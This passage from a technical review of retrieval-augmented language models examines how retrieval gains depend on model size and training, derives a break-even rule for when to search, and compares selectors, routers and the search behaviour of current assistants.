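The largest model provides some evidence that retrieval also helps with text a model has been trained on more than once. Its training covered Wikipedia 3.6 times and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, eight times, and retrieval still raised its MMLU score by 5.5 points. But it was trained on most of its web pages no more than once, and the MMLU results don't show which source each useful passage came from.

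The gain also did not come mainly from copied exam questions. About 14% of MMLU appears somewhere in these datasets, but removing documents that overlapped with the questions changed the gain little. Matching the gain from retrieval would take more extra training in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may give a model not only more facts but also more opportunity to process the question. That extra processing would be a benefit of context that none of the three views describes.

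### How the gain changes with model size

Accuracy gains thus grow with model size in one experiment and shrink in the other. These results hardly conflict, because the largest model in the first is half the size of the smallest in the second. The gain may rise at first because very small models get better at using passages as they grow, then fall because the shrinking number of errors matters more once models use passages well. This is a guess, and the two studies used different training data and search programs, but Fang and colleagues' models show a similar rise and fall. A model without retrieval would have needed 5.3 times as much training computation to match their smallest model with retrieval, 7.2 times as much for the next size, and 2.9 times as much for the largest.

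Earlier work suggests that the turning point depends on the task. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) built a search collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and tested it with existing models, including partly trained versions. On simple factual questions, weak Pythia models benefited from retrieval about as much as better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU and a set of medical exam questions, even a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters stayed near chance with retrieval, while the OLMo models improved. Models seem to learn to copy a name out of a passage earlier in training than they learn to use a passage to choose between exam answers.

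The benefit also varied by task. With the full collection, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA but only from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU.

The rescue rate, the share of a model's closed-book failures that retrieval corrects, is a clearer measure of how well models use what they retrieve. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions. With 22 million web documents to search, each model's rescue rate was between 16% and 21%, so model size made little difference.

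However, the models did not fail on the same questions. The 14-billion-parameter model can answer many of the easier ones unaided, so its failures are probably on more obscure facts, which are harder to search for. An equal rescue rate on harder questions would mean that it used the retrieved passages better. The same problem also affects Ning and colleagues' finding that the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters used retrieved text most efficiently. They divided each model's rescue rate by the share of questions for which the search had found the answer, but they seem to have calculated that share over all questions, not just the ones the model had failed.

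Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models a passage that contained the answer, which removed most of the uncertainty about the search. As the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the rescue rate rose from 10% to 15% and the harm rate fell from 57% to 42%. The direction is plausible, but the rates are far worse than in other studies. In the WiTQA experiments described earlier, a model with 60 million parameters answered 78% of questions correctly from supporting passages. Pandey used compressed versions of the models and chose passages that contained the words of the answer, whether or not they supported it. He also counted only exact matches. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's rescue rate to about 21%.

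Larger models also gain less from retrieval in tasks that combine images and text in many languages. *M4-RAG* (2025) found that the largest models did as well or better without retrieval, and suggests that their stored knowledge competes with the retrieved evidence. That is possible, but larger models may also gain less because they make fewer errors that retrieval could correct, as in Fang and colleagues' results.

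### Exchanging training text for searchable text

A developer with a fixed amount of text could train on all of it or keep some back for searching. To compare the two uses, Singh and colleagues asked how much more training text a model without retrieval would need to reach the same perplexity. If a model trained on D tokens does as well with retrieval as one trained on D_eff tokens without it, each of the R searchable tokens replaces

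σ = (D_eff − D)/R

training tokens. Beyond about five training tokens per parameter, σ was typically above one, and it kept rising as training continued.

This is compatible with the finding that retrieval lowers perplexity less in well-trained models, because the benefit of extra training shrinks even faster. Suppose that the part of perplexity due to limited training text is 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens in billions. At 4 billion tokens, this part is 0.5. If retrieval lowers it by 0.1, the model does as well as one trained on 6.25 billion tokens, which is 2.25 billion more. At 25 billion tokens, it is 0.2. Retrieval might now lower it by only 0.05, but matching that through training would take 44.4 billion tokens. That is 19.4 billion more, over eight times the extra text needed in the first case.

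A high σ can therefore simply reflect that more training barely helps. On Natural Questions, σ rose from 0.2 at one training token per parameter to 14 at a hundred, which is believable. On CommonsenseQA, it was already 678 at one token per parameter. Extra training text hardly lowers perplexity on that benchmark, so the formula converts even a modest gain from retrieval into a very large amount of text. On OpenBookQA, σ was negative at a hundred tokens per parameter. All these figures are based on perplexity, so they don't show how much training text retrieval would replace if the goal is accuracy.

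Making text searchable also takes computation. The search program used a model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any of the models it served, to convert every passage into a searchable form. For the smallest model, this took about 12 times as much computation as training, and for the largest, about a quarter as much.

That search model was the only one used in the main experiments, and better searches would probably change the results. When Singh and colleagues added the correct answer to the search query, which no real user could do, the gains on factual and common-sense questions increased, especially for larger models. Five full passages total about 4,500 tokens, slightly more than these models can read at once, so some of the retrieved text may have been cut off.

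### Training that changes what a model stores

The training text determines what a model can store, but the way the model is trained also affects how much it does store. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its parameters when that information is available earlier in the text it is reading.

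Researchers trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only how much text a model could process at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Performance on closed-book multiple-choice questions improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models were small and trained only on books, so they can't have learned many of the answers, but the same pattern appeared at all four model sizes. The pattern disappeared when the researchers kept the long sequences but removed the connections between distant parts of the text.

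In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled the context directly. They gave Qwen3 models extra training on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents before each question. For some models all eight were about the subject of the question, for some half were, and for the rest none were. Models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions when the documents supported the right answer, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

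In these models, the context gain grew both because accuracy with helpful documents rose and because closed-book accuracy fell. The models were all trained on the same questions, so the difference can't come from which questions they had seen.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a method that deliberately uses this effect. During training, facts about people, places and things appear as the results of database lookups. The model isn't trained to predict those results, so it learns to look facts up instead of storing them. The resulting models were more accurate on facts than ordinary ones and no worse at general language tasks. A large gain from context in such a model would reflect missing knowledge, as the gap-filling view holds, but only because the developers had designed the training to leave that knowledge out.

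## Deciding when to retrieve and what to supply

The operator of a question-answering system has to decide whether a search is likely to help with each question. That depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly without one, whether or not its parameters hold the fact, because a passage that helps the model use a stored fact is as valuable as one that supplies a missing fact.

### The break-even point

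Let p be the probability that a model answers a question correctly without a search. With rescue rate r and harm rate h, retrieval adds r(1 − p) − hp correct answers on average. Let c be the cost of a search, measured in correct answers. A value of 0.02 means that the operator would pay for 50 searches to gain one correct answer. Retrieval is worthwhile when

r(1 − p) − hp > c,

which is the same as

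p < (r − c)/(r + h).

The PopQA results for GPT-3 give r = 0.26 and h = 0.29. With no penalty for searching (c = 0), GPT-3 should search when its chance of being right without retrieval is below 0.26/(0.26 + 0.29), or about 47%. With c = 0.02, the threshold falls to 43%. At least one of GPT-3's two answers, with and without retrieval, was right for 51% of questions, so a perfect selector would have reached 51% accuracy, 10 points more than retrieving every time.

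The break-even point depends heavily on the search program. Based on the PopQA rates, it is about 92% for paragraphs that contained the answer and about 6% for those that did not. A system with a reliable search program should therefore search even when the model probably knows the answer. If the threshold was tuned on a weak search program, the system will skip too many searches once the program improves.

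The rule also needs the values of r and h for questions near the threshold, because averages over a whole dataset can be misleading, for example if the questions a model is least sure of are also the hardest to search for.

### Popularity thresholds

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced a rule that retrieves only when the page views of a question's subject fall below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for each kind of question that gave the best accuracy on a development set. GPT-3's best score with this rule was 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best fixed policy. In that version, GPT-3 used retrieved paragraphs for obscure subjects and passages it had written itself for popular ones, so some of the gain may have come from the self-written passages.

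The rule saved modest amounts of time and money. Open models ran up to 9% faster than with constant retrieval, and on EntityQuestions the rule cut GPT-3's fees by 15% with no loss of accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because the best thresholds had them retrieve almost every time.

Maekawa and colleagues based a rule on their Wikipedia counts instead of page views. It improved accuracy by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4 compared with a fixed policy. But in the same study, two search programs trained on question-answering data about Wikipedia found a passage containing the answer more often than any of the models recalled the answer, even for common facts about common subjects. These programs may do worse on other sources.

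These results are from 2022 to 2024, and models now store far more rare facts. Popularity can still help estimate p, because it predicts whether a model will recall what it has stored. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro with thinking recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had encoded and 96% of the popular ones. The model should search for neither group if the break-even point is 47%, and only for the rare facts if it is 92%.

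### Model confidence and software documentation

A model's own confidence estimates p more directly than the fame of the subject does. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested this measure in programming. Programs use cloud services by calling functions with fixed names and arguments, and models often invent functions that do not exist. Each of the 622 tasks was a short Python program that stopped just before a call to a function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. "Rare" functions appear at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and "common" ones appear more than 100 times.

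In their selective method, the model first writes the call without help. It receives documentation only if the function it named does not exist, or if it gave any part of the name a probability below 80%. The researchers set the search program to return the right documentation half the time. The table shows the share of valid calls by GPT-4o:

| | Rare functions | Medium | Common functions | All |
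|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| Documentation every time | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| Selective | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

The selective method retrieved documentation for 51% of the rare functions and 3% of the common ones. It scored higher than constant retrieval even on rare functions, probably because it skipped retrieval for many of the calls that GPT-4o already had right. The score measures only whether a call fits the function's documented form, not whether the program works.

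These results also test the equation behind the break-even rule. If r and h are the same for rare and common functions, GPT-4o's gains on those two groups imply that r is about 43% and h about 45%, with a break-even point of 49%. The equation then predicts a loss of 25.9 points on functions of medium frequency, and the measured loss was 25.3. The predictions for the other four models in the comparison are also within two points. So documentation seems to have helped more with rare functions simply because the models got more of them wrong, at least with a search program that was right half the time.

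Relying on a model's confidence to decide when to retrieve fails when the model is sure of a wrong answer. Checking whether the function exists catches some of these errors, but most factual questions have no equivalent check. With this check alone, StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, had 85% accuracy on common functions, compared with 67% when documentation was always supplied. On rare functions, its accuracy was 36%, compared with 46%, because it sometimes named a real function that was the wrong one, which the check cannot catch.

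### Predicting the benefit of a search

A trained predictor can use more information than popularity or confidence alone. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared many such predictors on the question sets Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and TriviaQA. It tested the models Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B with the search programs BM25 and E5, the more capable of the two. Each model answered every question with and without the top five passages from Wikipedia.

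Each answer received three scores from 0 to 1. "Similarity" compares numerical representations of the answer and the reference answer. "Match" comes from a model that takes both texts as input together and rates how close they are in meaning. "Entailment" estimates whether the reference implies the answer. The gain from retrieval is the logarithm of the ratio of the score with passages to the score without them.

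Predictors that used only the question's words and how common they are in the collection were nearly useless, with correlations with the actual gain of roughly 0 to 0.1. Three trained predictors did much better:

- Bert-Ret reads the question and the retrieved passages.
- Internal Prober reads the answering model's internal state just before it would start to answer, once with the passages and once without.
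- Bert-Gen-2A reads the question, the passages and both finished answers.

Each became a selector that used the passages only if it predicted a positive gain. The table gives the results for Falcon with BM25. The last three columns show how much of the gap between always retrieving and using an ideal selector each one closed.

| Questions and scale | Never | Always | Ideal | Bert-Ret | Internal Prober | Bert-Gen-2A |
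|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, similarity | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.813 | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| NQ, match | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.339 | 0% | 18% | 22% |
| NQ, entailment | 0.309 | 0.387 | 0.476 | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| HotpotQA, similarity | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0% | 19% | 50% |
| HotpotQA, match | 0.188 | 0.331 | 0.376 | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| HotpotQA, entailment | 0.230 | 0.386 | 0.443 | 9% | 4% | 23% |
| TriviaQA, similarity | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0% | 32% | 79% |
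| TriviaQA, match | 0.474 | 0.591 | 0.658 | 5% | 19% | 57% |
| TriviaQA, entailment | 0.607 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 10% | 26% | 34% |

Across both models and both search programs, Bert-Gen-2A covered between −6% and 84% of the distance. A negative figure means it did worse than always retrieving. The selectors helped less with E5, the better search program, than with BM25. Internal Prober covered 4% to 60% with BM25 but −4% to 33% with E5.

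These shares are probably too generous, because each selector was trained on the same scale later used to evaluate it. When GPT-4o judged the answers for Falcon with BM25 instead, no selector covered more than 32%, and Bert-Gen-2A did worse than always retrieving in two of its three versions on HotpotQA. On NQ, retrieving at all mattered much more than choosing when to do it, since retrieval raised the average score from 0.380 to 0.477 and the best selector raised it only slightly further, to 0.501.

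Whether retrieval appears to help can depend on the choice of scale. On NQ with BM25, retrieval lowered Llama's entailment score from 0.439 to 0.329 but raised its similarity and match scores. Internal Prober covered 60% of the distance on the entailment scale, but a system that never retrieved would have covered 53%.

The ideal selector's score is also an inflated target. The selector always takes the better of two answers, so it would score above either policy even if the passages only changed the answers at random.

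All three trained predictors need the retrieved passages, so they can decide whether to use search results but cannot avoid the search itself. Internal Prober does save computation, because it avoids generating 82–95% of the text the model would need to write both answers. The tests covered only models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Internal Prober needs access to a model's internal state, which most commercial providers do not offer.

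### Which search program to trust

Different search programs suit different questions. BM25 matches words, which helps with unusual names but can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. In *R³AG*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a router that reads the question and picks one of eight search programs, or none, before any search. The router learned from a language model's ratings of the retrieved passages and from whether the answering model then got the question right. The second signal matters because a relevant passage can still lead a model to the wrong answer.

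With Llama-3-8B answering, average accuracy on the same three sets of questions was:

| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32.3% |
| BM25 for every question | 26.5% |
| E5-large, the best single program | 41.3% |
| Best single program for each dataset | 41.5% |
| R³AG's router | 43.1% |

In this test, BM25 hurt more than it helped, while the best program added 9 points and the router added less than 2 more. Two older methods did worse than using E5-large every time. FLARE, which searches when the model's confidence drops, reached 33.3%, and Adaptive-RAG, which uses a trained classifier to judge how complex a question is, reached 40.5%.

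The router chose not to search for 38% of TriviaQA questions, 15% of NQ questions and 10% of HotpotQA questions. The model answered 76%, 44% and 32% of these correctly, compared with its closed-book averages of 55%, 22% and 19%. The comparison shows only that the model knows more of the answers to these questions. This is not enough to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the router reliably recognises when retrieval is unnecessary, because the model still got about two thirds of the HotpotQA questions in this group wrong, and a search might have corrected some.

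The router's advantage may also be specific to the model it trained with. Without retraining, the router scored 40.8% with Qwen3-8B, slightly below the 41.3% from using the best single program for each dataset but well above the 36.4% from choosing programs at random.

### What to put in the passage

A short extract can be nearly as useful as a full document. Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B different parts of the documentation, always for the right function. The function's name alone raised valid calls from 42% to 53%, and a description of its purpose did no better. A list of its arguments raised them to 87% using about 50 tokens, compared with 89% for the full documentation, which took nearly 700. The model mostly lacked the exact form of the call, so a description of the function's purpose could not help much.

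The best passage may also depend on what the model believes beforehand. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, sorted models' knowledge of each question into five states. They asked nine models three-option questions 100 times each, in 20 different wordings, and used statistical tests to find which answers the model favoured. A model can:

- consistently favour the right answer
- waver between the right answer and a wrong one
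- show no preference, or mostly give invalid replies
- waver between wrong answers
- consistently favour one wrong answer.

A single measure of uncertainty misses some of these differences. A model that gives three answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time has two equally likely leading answers, while one that gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time has one clear leading answer. Their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is almost identical.

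Passages that supported the right answer increased the share of consistently correct answers for every model on all four datasets, two general and two medical. They also sometimes left a model with no clear preference, possibly because they were long. In all five states, a passage's length and how predictable the model found its text helped predict whether it would move the model to the consistently right answer. Similar features mattered for models that wavered between answers, whether or not the right answer was among them. The features that mattered for consistently wrong models differed most from those for the other states.

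To test whether changing these features would help, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the passages. Ordinary summaries made models less likely to reach the right answer. Summaries that also kept the question's wording and stayed fluent helped in every state except the consistently wrong one. In that state, adding the source, such as a Wikipedia title or the details of a medical paper, worked better. Combining both changes raised the success rate by 4.3 points on average.

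The result for consistently wrong models fits the competition view, since correcting a firmly held error seems to require a different kind of passage. But the version with sources also included an instruction to prefer the passage to the model's own knowledge, which may explain much of the result. That instruction would be risky in practice, because every passage in the study supported the right answer, while real searches often return some that do not.

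### Models that choose their own searches

Many current assistants decide when to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 200 multiple-choice questions about well-known facts and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. With search available, both answered 83% of the news questions correctly, compared with 37% and 24% without it.

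Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On the rest, it chose "not enough information" more than half the time. It seems to have often detected that it lacked the information without then searching for it, although it may just choose that option often. It was also instructed to search only for current or obscure information, an instruction GPT-5 mini did not receive because of an error in the test program.

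On real requests, models differ even more. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models released between February and May 2026 the same 1,000 prompts from actual users. They then repeated the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search turned off. A language model rated the accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5:

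| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search made three of the models more accurate and Claude slightly less accurate, though Claude's answers became more complete. The ratings are rough, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time. The prompts are also broader than the short factual questions in the earlier studies.

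Amani and colleagues infer from the last column that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But the prompts they answered without searching may have been easier, and the study did not test whether searching would have improved the answers. Standing instructions also affect the decision, but less than the choice of model. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, the older o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

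More searching can also make models more likely to answer questions that have no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The computation used per correct response doubled. When o4-mini was allowed up to 19 searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but it kept using more computation and declined fewer unanswerable questions. The break-even rule assumes that every question has an answer, so a system that receives many flawed questions should search less than the rule suggests.

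Skipping unneeded searches therefore still saves money, and it can keep a model from answering a question it should decline. It is less clear whether it still improves accuracy on ordinary factual questions. On the well-known facts in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, all five models scored at least 98.5% without search, so searching could add almost nothing. None of these three studies measured the harm from unneeded searches, which would require making current models search for questions they normally answer from memory.

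### Needs that do not depend on what the model stores

Popularity and confidence can both be misleading when an answer has recently changed. The football world champions are a popular subject, and a model may be confident in the outdated answer "Argentina", so a system that relies on either signal may not retrieve. It needs some other sign that the answer may have changed. Current models seem to rely partly on the question's wording. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched when answering 98–99% of news questions that included a cue such as "2025" or "recent", but only 77–82% of those without one.

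The decision is easiest for private data. If a company's internal records were never in the training text, p is close to zero unless the model can guess the answer. Retrieval is then worthwhile whenever r is greater than c, and *TILES* showed that r can be high on private tasks.

A source that a reader can check has a value of its own, even when the answer was already right. If v is that value, measured in correct answers like the cost of a search, the break-even point becomes

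p = (r + v − c)/(r + h).

When v − c exceeds h, this threshold rises above 100%, so the system should search even if the model is certain to be right. With GPT-3's rates on PopQA, that happens when the source is worth about 0.29 correct answers more than the search costs. A source could easily be worth that much in medicine or law.

However, a search does not guarantee a checkable answer. Amani and colleagues found that models took some claims from pages they had retrieved but did not cite. Claims that no retrieved page supported probably came from the models' stored knowledge, and these were often inaccurate.
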